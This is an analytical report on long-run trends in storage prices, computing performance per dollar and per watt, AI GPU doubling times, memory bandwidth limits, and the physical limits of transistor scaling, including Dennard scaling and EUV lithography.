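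David Rosenthal expected little help from these other causes in the years that followed, but the IBM series suggests they helped somewhat. Density growth of 8.5 percent a year alone would have lowered prices by 7.8 percent a year, but they fell by 13 percent. On a logarithmic scale, density accounts for about 59 percent of the decline. The shift to large drives explains some of the rest, as does the increase in the number of platters, the disks inside a drive. Rosenthal and colleagues thought very few more platters would fit, but makers began filling large drives with helium, which reduces drag, and Seagate's large drives now hold ten platters. Adding platters saves less than raising density, because each platter costs money, but it spreads the cost of the motor, case and electronics over more data.

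Starting in 2012 also makes the later decline look steeper, because the floods were still keeping prices high. If the floods raised that year's average by a third, the underlying Kryder rate was about 11 percent rather than 13.

Flash prices, by contrast, fell more slowly than density growth alone would imply. Density growth of 31 percent a year would lower prices by 24 percent a year if a square inch of chip always cost the same, but prices fell by only 17 percent a year. Each added layer of cells needs more manufacturing steps, so a square inch of chip, already expensive, has become more so. At 2025 prices and the highest densities, a square inch of flash holds about $160 worth of storage and a square inch of disk surface about $4. Flash therefore costs more than four times as much per terabyte as disk, even though it is almost nine times as dense.

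A lower Kryder rate has a large effect on anyone who has to keep data for decades. Suppose an archive replaces its disks every five years and never stops. Ignoring interest and running costs, it will spend

P / (1 − (1 − k)^5)

in total, where P is the price of the first set of disks and k is the Kryder rate. At 29 percent a year, the rate that matches a two-year doubling of density, all future replacements together add only 22 percent to the first purchase. At 13 percent they double it. This is the concern behind the work of Rosenthal and colleagues, who found that plans for digital archives assumed that prices would keep falling as before.

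### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

Lauhoff and Shahidi's data end in 2025, when the average price of a terabyte of disk was still falling slightly, from $16 to $15. By then AI companies were buying storage faster than makers could supply it. Disk drives had been disappearing from personal computers for a decade, and their makers had not built factories for growth. But about 80 percent of the data in the cloud was still on disks, according to 虎嗅网's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the disk industry.

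Western Digital's chief executive said early in 2026 that the company was "pretty much sold out" for the year. By August, supply was sold out through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, so a buyer without a contract would wait at least 16 months. In October, Seagate told investors that long-term agreements covered most of its supply of large data-centre drives until the end of 2028, and that some ran to 2030.

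How much prices have risen depends on who is buying. Large customers negotiate contract prices in advance. Others pay the spot price for immediate delivery, or the retail price in a shop.

| Price | Latest change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Disk, industry average per gigabyte | up 14% in a year | second quarter of 2026 |
| Disk, Seagate's average per terabyte | up about 35% in a year | quarter to October 2, 2026 |
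| Disks and SSDs, retail | doubled | September 2026 |
| Flash, industry revenue per terabyte | nearly four times the 2025 level | 2026, estimate |
| Flash, contract | up 8% to 13% in a quarter | fourth quarter of 2026, forecast |
| Flash, spot | down about 20% in two weeks | November 2026 |

The industry average for disks comes from 虎嗅网, and the retail figure from Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. Retail buyers fare worst because makers serve data centres first. *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (TechNews, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that this had left ordinary disks scarce and that contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, by growing amounts. The largest buyers have long contracts, so they face an increase only when they renew.

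Most of Seagate's added revenue became gross profit. Its quarterly revenue rose by 61 percent in a year to $4.23 billion, while the cost of the goods it sold rose by only 13 percent, to $1.81 billion (鲍, 2026, *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*). Seagate shipped 220 exabytes in the quarter (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*), which works out to about $19.20 of revenue and $8.20 of cost per terabyte. Its gross margin rose from 39.4 to 57.3 percent. At the old margin, the same drives would have sold for about $13.50 per terabyte, less than the industry's 2025 average.

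The 35 percent in the table is an estimate from these accounts. Seagate's cost per terabyte was falling by a mid-single-digit percentage. If the drop was 5 percent, the company shipped about 19 percent more terabytes than a year earlier and charged about 35 percent more for each.

Flash prices have risen much further. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects flash revenue of $419.3 billion in 2027, 29 percent more than in 2026. This implies about $325 billion for 2026. Even if makers shipped 30 percent more bits than in 2025, their revenue would average $250 per terabyte, up from less than $70 in 2025. The trend from 2012 to 2025, a decline of 17 percent a year, puts the price at $250 in 2018. Finished drives cost even more. A 30-terabyte SSD for data centres reached $22,600 in August, or about $750 per terabyte.

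Flash seems too expensive to replace hard disks in data centres, even during a disk shortage. 虎嗅网 estimates that data centres would switch if flash cost two to three times as much as disk, but that in 2026 it costs about 20 times as much. Some of the demand seems to have gone to tape instead. TechSpot's *Magnetic tape storage is booming again* reports that LTO makers shipped 57 percent more capacity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

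### How long the higher prices may last

The rise in flash prices is already ending. In early November, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers saw no room to raise prices further after about 18 months of increases. Two weeks later, Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026) cited TrendForce's explanation that Chinese cloud companies, which were short of AI processors and had plenty of storage in stock, had cut their 2027 orders by more than American companies were adding. Meanwhile, flash makers plan to invest 27 percent more in 2027 and supply 25 to 30 percent more bits.

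TrendForce expects flash contract prices to fall by up to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall for every type of flash from the second quarter. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) instead puts the start of the decline in the second quarter. TrendForce expects average prices in the fourth quarter of 2027 to be 20 to 25 percent lower than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026).

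Such forecasts change quickly. At the start of October, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by 15 to 20 percent in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), but within seven weeks it cut that to 8 to 13 percent. Samsung, which makes both flash and working memory, expects memory in general to stay scarce until 2028. Even if TrendForce is right about 2027, a fall of 20 to 25 percent is only a little more than flash prices used to fall in a normal year, and it would start from a far higher price. Revenue growth of 29 percent on 25 to 30 percent more bits would also leave the average price for the whole of 2027 about the same as for 2026. Still, memory chip prices usually rise when supply runs short and fall once makers invest, and little here suggests that flash has stopped getting cheaper to make.

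Only three companies make hard disks, and the two largest, with 89 percent of revenue in 2025, do not plan to build more drives. Seagate intends to ship about 25 percent more exabytes each year solely by putting more data on each platter. 虎嗅网 estimates that demand for data-centre drives is growing by 40 to 50 percent a year and supply by 30 to 35 percent, which left supply about 300 exabytes short in 2026. It expects no large increase in supply before 2028. Toshiba, the smallest of the three, does plan to expand, and Udinmwen (2026) describes its bet on hard drives in *Toshiba is chasing a bigger slice of the AI storage boom*. 虎嗅网 expects the expansion to raise Toshiba's share only from 11.2 to 16.8 percent.

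Disk prices have risen since 2025 mostly because margins rose, as they did after the floods, rather than because of the technology. Density grew by 18 percent in 2025, twice the average since 2012. Seagate's costs per terabyte are still falling, though more slowly than its earlier 15 percent a year, because its components have become more expensive. The lasting change in disks was the slowdown in density growth around 2010, whereas margins can come down again.

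It is uncertain whether prices will return to the 13 percent trend. If they do, the average price will be about $10 per terabyte in 2028. Seagate could sell at that price and keep its margin from the autumn of 2025 if its costs resume falling by 15 percent a year. If its costs fall by only 5 percent a year, its margin would have to drop to about 25 percent, less than half its current level. Seagate is under little pressure to accept that, because it has only two competitors and has contracts that run as far as 2030.

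## Measurements of computing speed per dollar and per watt

An inflation-adjusted dollar bought about seven trillion times as much computation in 2006 as in 1850, according to *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007). Almost all of that gain came after the mid-1940s. Ordinary processors have improved much more slowly since about 2005, but the processors used for AI have kept doubling in speed about every year and a half. The AI figures need more care than the older ones because they are theoretical top speeds, and part of the increase comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers.

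### The cost of computation since 1850

Nordhaus measured clerks, adding machines and computers in one unit, setting the speed of a person calculating by hand at 1. Such a person adds two five-digit numbers in roughly 7 seconds and multiplies them in roughly 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he linked several measures. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For early computers, he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers, and for recent ones, he used scores on test programs such as SPEC. His cost figure is mostly the purchase price, spread over the machine's use assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

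Before the Second World War, the best machines calculated 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the cost of a computation fell by less than 1 percent a year. Progress sped up around 1944, more than ten years before the first integrated circuit, as relays and then vacuum tubes replaced gears. The amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980, and every 1.1 years after that. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent a year, where 69 percent would mean doubling every year.)

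Nordhaus's index links different tests in a chain, so large errors could build up over a trillionfold range. To check, a colleague of Nordhaus had a PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this direct test, compared with 410 billion times in the chained index. The choice of modern test makes a bigger difference. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew by 86 percent a year in Nordhaus's index but by 68 percent in WorldBench, a set of tests based on everyday PC programs.

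Nordhaus also found that from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law, even when the law is taken as a doubling every 18 months. Transistors switched faster as they shrank in those years, so counting them understates the gain in speed.

### Computations per kilowatt-hour

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) combined computing speeds, mostly from Nordhaus, with measurements of the power each computer drew at full load. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend that became known as Koomey's law.

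The trend began before computers used chips. From 1946 to 1958, the energy efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years, partly because heat made tubes unreliable, which gave designers good reason to reduce it. Around 1960, when transistors were replacing tubes, the most efficient computers on sale performed about 100 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient.

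Energy efficiency improved more slowly after 2000 than the long-term average suggests. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reanalyzes the same data and finds a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. Newer figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 match that trend almost exactly. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Efficiency rises 14-fold in ten years at the new rate, compared with 83-fold at the old one.

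These figures apply only to computers running at full load. In 2011 Koomey and colleagues noted that business servers came close to full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time, and desktops even less. Koomey later found that efficiency in typical use, which includes long idle periods, had improved faster than peak efficiency from 2008 to 2016. Efficiency in typical use matters a great deal for laptops but probably less for AI, since companies try to keep their expensive AI processors busy.

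### The slowdown in ordinary processors

Jeffrey Dean of Google (2019) reported in a conference paper, *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, that the performance of general-purpose processors doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every 2 years from 2003 to 2010. By 2019, engineers expected the next doubling to take 20 years.

For computing per dollar, *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using SPEC scores and the release prices of processors. SPEC's "speed" score measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and its "rate" score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Extra processing units on a chip raise the rate score much more than the speed score. Growth in speed scores slowed around 2005, when clock speeds stopped rising, while rate scores kept growing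 at their earlier pace until about 2015.

| Series | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years |
| | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour (Koomey) | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years |
| | after 2000 | 2.6 years |
| General-purpose processor speed (Dean) | 1985–2003 | 1.5 years |
| | 2003–2010 | 2 years |
| | from then on, expected | 20 years |
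| Processor computing per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 21 years |

Coyle and Hampton give the figure in the last row as a fall in the cost of computation of 1.4 percent a year after 2015, but they use base-10 logarithms, in which a doubling every year is 30 percent. The ordinary rate is a fall of about 3 percent a year. That rate depends heavily on one of their four scores, the one for the speed of decimal arithmetic, by which computing became 15 percent more expensive each year. The other three average out to a doubling of computing per dollar every 7.7 years. Pandemic shortages probably made the slowdown look worse, though it started before them. Coyle and Hampton also write in their abstract that the decline slowed in the mid-2010s "but not earlier". This is hard to reconcile with their own rates for processors, which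 fell by half after 2005.

### Nvidia's data-centre processors, 2007 to 2025

The fullest record for AI hardware comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres from 2007 to 2025. They fitted each quantity Y to the curve

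Y = α × e^(βt),

where t is the year. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so an ordinary regression gives its slope β, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. They did this once for all models and once for the best model of each year.

Speed here means the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of decimal numbers) a computer performs per second, written FLOP/s. A computer can store such a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. Memory bandwidth is how much data can move between the processor and its separate memory chips each second.

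| Quantity | Doubling time, all models | Doubling time, best of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | 1.5 years |
| 64-bit speed (models with many 64-bit units) | 2.05 years | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Rated power | 15 years | 8.45 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
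| 16-bit speed per watt | 1.6 years | 1.57 years |

The best models gain speed faster than the rest, but their prices also rise faster, so their speed per dollar improves slightly more slowly. Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia usually announces no official price for these products, and the researchers found one for only 68 of the 102 models. They also did not adjust prices for inflation. Adjusting for annual inflation of 2.5 percent would shorten the doubling time for speed per dollar from 2.0 years to about 1.9.

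The 16-bit trend mixes 16-bit and 32-bit speeds, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit arithmetic hardware before 2016 and the researchers used the 32-bit speed for earlier models. The 64-bit figures avoid this problem, and they grow more slowly. At 16 bits, speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, which looks like a return to Koomey's original law. At 64 bits, it rose by only 32 to 34 percent a year, doubling about every 2.4 years, which is close to what Koomey found for computers after 2000. Neither figure is quite comparable with his, because he measured the power of whole computers and Del Sozzo and colleagues used the rated power of the GPU.

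### Performance per dollar of the chips people bought

A list of models counts a product that hardly anyone bought as heavily as one that sold in the millions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, avoided this in a 2026 estimate by weighting 24 AI chips by their sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025 it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × bits × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold),

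where the sums run over all the chips. Multiplying speed by the number of bits keeps a chip from gaining credit merely for switching to shorter numbers. Prices are estimates of what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars.

By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and H200, Nvidia's main AI processors of the time. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation, which accounted for 79 percent of spending by the end of 2025.

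Twelve quarters of data with one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend. The first and last quarters alone, at 0.56 and 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, imply growth of 40 percent a year. However, a longer comparison supports the estimate of a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which implies the same doubling time.

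Multiplying by the number of bits doesn't completely remove the effect of shorter numbers. The B300, a GPU in the MIT data from the same Blackwell Ultra generation as the GB300, does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Multiplied by the number of bits, these figures become 36,000 trillion and 56,000 trillion. The 4-bit figure is higher because Nvidia gave the chip extra 4-bit capacity, which only helps buyers who use 4-bit numbers. That extra capacity probably explains most of the 32 percent advantage in performance per dollar that Epoch AI gives the GB300 over the slightly older GB200.

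### Why published doubling times differ

Most published doubling times for AI hardware lie between 1.3 and 2.5 years. A ten-year forecast based on the shorter time gives a gain of about 200-fold, compared with 16-fold for the longer one.

An older Epoch AI estimate, Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024), covers more than 170 AI chips from several makers. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) repeats a 2022 estimate that GPU speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years.

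| Estimate | What doubled | Chips | Number format | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed | Nvidia's best of each year | 16-bit | 1.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed | 102 Nvidia models | 16-bit | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI | Speed per dollar paid | 24 models, by sales | Speed × bits | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed per dollar at launch | 68 Nvidia models | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
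| Rahman | Speed | Over 170 models | 16-bit, matrix units counted separately | 2.3 years |
| Our World in Data | Speed per dollar | GPUs | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | Speed per dollar, 2015–2022 | GPUs | 32-bit | 3.7 years |

Some of these numbers do not conflict, because some are for speed and others are for speed per dollar. Nvidia's launch prices rose by 15 percent a year, which alone lengthens a doubling time of 1.4 years for speed to 2.0 years for speed per dollar.

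Del Sozzo and colleagues disagree with Epoch AI's older work about which chips to count. They object that a list of 170 models gives too much weight to seldom-used ones, and that Epoch AI analysed matrix units, the specialised circuits that do most AI arithmetic, separately from a chip's other arithmetic units. They estimate that 32-bit speed grew 51 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimated 28 percent. For 32-bit speed per dollar, however, their estimates are 31 and 30 percent. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose unusually fast in both speed and price, so the choice of chips makes much less difference to estimates of the speed a fixed budget can buy.

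Measured price-performance depends heavily on the number format. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling of price-performance about every two years for the GPUs used in machine learning, and a further gain of up to tenfold from lower-precision formats. A study's estimate of the doubling time can easily shift by half a year depending on whether it includes the gain from lower precision and how many years it spreads that gain over.

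Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. A chip's launch price stays fixed, but Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI used the cost of having those chips made. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. This is partly because the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin, and an outside buyer of Google's chips would probably have to pay a margin in some form too.

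The estimate also depends on the years chosen. Coyle and Hampton used the GPU data behind the 2.5-year figure but let the trend change in 2015. They found a doubling time of 2.1 years before 2015 and 3.7 years after. Their data exclude matrix units, which arrived in 2017, so the slower rate applies to a kind of arithmetic that Nvidia no longer prioritized.

The table's estimates all use peak speed, which Nvidia calculates at a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Nordhaus, like Coyle and Hampton, used the time that real programs took to run, at least for modern computers, so a doubling time of 1.4 years for GPUs is not directly comparable with their doubling times for processors.

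Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years is the best estimate of how fast the computing speed AI companies get per dollar has grown recently. For arithmetic in an unchanged number format over a longer period, 2 to 2.5 years is a safer estimate.

### Huang's law and the sources of the gains

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law predicts. Like Moore's law, it has several versions. Coyle and Hampton state it as a doubling of GPU performance every 1.08 years. In a 2024 talk, Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the Blackwell B200. That is a doubling every 0.8 years.

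The two speeds measure different things. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. The B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Sparsity doubles the stated speed. Halving the number of bits usually doubles it too, so going from 16 bits to 4 gives another factor of four. Without these, the gain is about 130-fold. The B200 has 208 billion transistors on two chips and the P100 has 15.3 billion on one, a ratio of 13.6. The thousandfold gain therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

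| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2024 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More transistors on each chip | 6.8 |
| Two chips in a package | 2 |
| More arithmetic per transistor, mainly from matrix units | 9.7 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Only the first factor is Moore's law in the usual sense. It can continue, but slowly, because chips are already at their maximum size and TSMC plans only small gains in density.

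Manufacturers can keep adding chips to a package as long as buyers will pay for the silicon and the electricity. The best model's rated power has already risen from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

Matrix units are effective because neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers. An ordinary arithmetic unit does one multiplication and one addition per step. Nvidia's first matrix unit, in 2017, did 64 of each per step by multiplying two 4-by-4 grids, and it used each number it fetched four times. A chip for neural networks can also omit much of the circuitry that speeds up ordinary programs, such as the parts that predict the next instruction. Dean reports that Google's first chip of this kind was 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs of its day and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

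But a designer can make this change only once. Making the matrix units larger in later chips helps somewhat, but after that designers have to take room from something else. Nvidia has taken it from 64-bit arithmetic, which helps AI users but hurts scientists who need 64-bit numbers. Its 64-bit speed peaked at 67 trillion operations per second and then fell, and by 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in that format.

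Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a string of digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets its scale. Multiplying two mantissas of M bits takes about (M + 1)² small adding circuits. Dean gives the count as 576 for 32-bit numbers, 121 for standard 16-bit numbers and 64 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed with a shorter mantissa. So nine bfloat16 multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. But 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more before they reach a single bit, and each halving reduces accuracy. Sparsity helps only when the data has enough zeros in the right places, and many users get no benefit from it.

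Gains were more ordinary after matrix units arrived. From the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022, speed rose about ninefold and the inflation-adjusted price rose by half, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). Speed therefore doubled every 1.6 years, and speed per dollar every 1.9. Complete systems had 3.8 times as many transistors, so each transistor did about 2.4 times as much arithmetic. Transistors stopped getting cheaper partway through this period. From the A100 of 2020 to the H100, a system's transistor count and price both rose by about half, and the price per transistor rose by 4 percent.

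Huang's law describes what Nvidia achieved but is a poor guide to the next eight years. If density doubles in that time, which is faster than TSMC plans, and AI users accept 2-bit numbers, the combined gain would be a factor of four. Another thousandfold gain would require a further factor of 250 from larger packages and better design. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even the slower trends they found will continue, because much of the growth came from measures such as shorter numbers and extra chips.

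### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

A processor can calculate only with data that has reached it, so memory bandwidth can limit its speed. The C870, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2007, did 0.35 trillion operations per second and could read 76.8 gigabytes per second from its memory. The B300 of 2025 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 7,700 gigabytes per second. Arithmetic speed rose 6,400-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold.

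Take a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that it learned in training, each stored in 16 bits. To produce one word for one user, the GPU has to read all the parameters, which come to 140 gigabytes, and do one multiplication and one addition with each. On a B300 this takes

- 140 / 7,700 = 0.018 seconds for reading, and
- 140 billion / 2,250 trillion = 0.00006 seconds for arithmetic.

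Reading a number from memory takes the GPU about 290 times as long as doing the two operations on it. The GPU can produce at most 55 words per second for this user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time, so doubling their speed would not raise that limit. On the C870, reading a 32-bit number took only about nine times as long as the two operations on it.

Companies get around much of the problem by serving many users at once. The GPU reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so with about 290 users the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In practice, each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth, which makes this harder. Training is less affected because it processes many words together. Storing parameters in 4 bits also reduces the model to 35 gigabytes and raises the limit for a single user to 220 words per second.

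High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips beside the processor, has kept the gap from growing faster. Nvidia introduced it in 2016, more than doubling the best bandwidth of the previous generation. But HBM is expensive, and bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8 percent a year across the GPUs whose prices Del Sozzo and colleagues could find. So where reading from memory is the bottleneck and the number format stays the same, the work a dollar of hardware can do has doubled about every nine years, compared with every two years for 16-bit arithmetic.

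## Physical limits on transistors

For about thirty years, each generation of smaller transistors let chip makers fit more transistors on a chip and switch them faster while, under Dennard scaling, using no more power per unit of area. When Dennard scaling ended, so did most of the gain in speed. Since then, engineers have kept shrinking circuits by changing the shape of the transistor, the light that prints it and the wiring around it. Most of the obstacles they now face come from present designs rather than from the limits of physics, which are much further away.

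### Why smaller transistors needed no extra power

Current in a transistor flows from the source to the drain through a strip of silicon called the channel. The terminal that controls it, the gate, sits on the channel with a thin insulating layer between them. Whenever a circuit switches, it charges or discharges the gates and wires connected to it, and the energy ends up as heat. The power is

P = C × V² × f,

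where C is the capacitance (the charge that gates and wires take up per volt), V the supply voltage and f the number of switches per second.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens if engineers divide every length in a transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, and divide the voltages by k as well. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so the transistor works as before. The rest follows in steps:

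- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit.
- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls to 1/k.
- Current also falls to 1/k. The time needed to move the charge is C × V / current, which falls to 1/k, so f can rise by k.
- Power per transistor becomes (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².

Power per unit of area does not change, because there are k² times as many transistors and each uses 1/k² of the power. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), k has typically been 1.4 per generation, which means twice as many transistors running 40 percent faster on the same power. Dennard and colleagues also built transistors in two sizes, one five times the other, and the transistors' electrical behaviour matched closely once the scales were adjusted by five.

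Manufacturers never followed the rule closely. They kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with old ones. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* reports that voltage then fell roughly in proportion to feature size. *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, shows it falling only with the square root of feature size, though it uses the maximum voltage in each specification. Designers also divided each instruction into more and shorter steps, which let them raise clock speeds far beyond the about 500 megahertz that faster transistors alone allowed. As a result, power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985, when Intel released its 386 processor, and 2005.

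### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Below that level, the current falls exponentially but never quite stops, because heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to get through. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor of this kind needs a 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage to cut this current tenfold. That figure depends on temperature and constants of nature, so it does not shrink with the transistor, as Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974.

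Leakage mattered little while threshold voltages were high. But figures from Horowitz and colleagues imply that a real transistor's leakage grows tenfold for about every 80 millivolts its threshold drops. One generation of Dennard scaling lowers a 0.4-volt threshold to 0.286 volts, which makes a transistor leak about 27 times as much when it is off. By the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use, so designers stopped lowering the threshold. They then had to stop lowering the supply voltage too, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold.

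Designers deliberately allow some leakage. Horowitz and colleagues report that a chip uses the least total power for a given speed when leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power. With a higher threshold voltage, the chip would leak less but need a higher supply voltage to run as fast.

The table shows what shrinking does to power with and without a falling voltage.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | Voltage and clock fixed |
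|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | k² |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² | k |
| Power per unit of area after five generations (k = 1.4) | 1 | 29 | 5.4 |

### Fixed clocks, many cores and idle silicon

Markov (2014) recounts in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Clock speeds levelled off across the industry, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Slower cores can run at a lower voltage. If halving the clock speed lets the voltage drop from 1 volt to 0.8, two cores can do the same work as one fast core using 64 percent of the switching power (0.8² = 0.64). Only programs that can divide their work between cores benefit from this power saving.

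Adding cores was only a partial solution because, even at a fixed clock speed, power per unit of area rises by 40 percent per generation (last column of the table). A chip with a fixed power budget must therefore leave a growing part of itself switched off, which engineers call dark silicon. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* modelled chips of fixed size and power from 2008 to 2018 and found that up to half of the chip might be dark by 2018. It projected that programs that divide well among cores would run 7.9 times as fast on optimistic assumptions and 3.7 times as fast on cautious ones, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled with each of the five generations.

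This forecast applied only partly to AI processors because their makers did not keep the power budget fixed. The rated power of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU rose more than sixfold from 2007 to 2025. Dark silicon also makes specialised circuits more attractive, since a matrix unit that is used only half the time takes up area but draws little power while idle.

### Printing smaller patterns

To print a circuit, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Light blurs, so the lines in a pattern cannot be arbitrarily close together. In a single exposure, the shortest distance at which a pattern can repeat is

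wavelength / (2 × NA),

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus. For the ultraviolet light that the industry relied on for years, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of about 1.4, this comes to 69 nanometres.

Manufacturers nevertheless used that light down to the 14-nanometre node. They computed distorted masks whose blurred image had the right shape, and lit them from an angle. They also printed some layers in several exposures, placing the lines of one between those of another. The formula still applied to each exposure, but the combined pattern could be finer than a single exposure allowed.

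Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary EUV machines have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33, and the shortest repeat distance they can print in a single exposure is 20.5 nanometres. The newest machines, called High NA, have an NA of 0.55, which reduces that distance to 12.3 nanometres. NA cannot exceed 1 in a vacuum, so a single exposure at this wavelength cannot print a repeat distance shorter than 6.75 nanometres.

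Intel now prints some layers of a laptop processor with High NA machines, as ASML announced in July (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Intel can also print these layers with ordinary EUV, so the new machines have not made the processor denser. They reduce the number of steps needed (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). In July, TSMC still considered the machines too expensive to adopt soon (Lapedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*), but by September both TSMC and Samsung had committed to them (Leong, 2026, *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*).

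### Control of the channel

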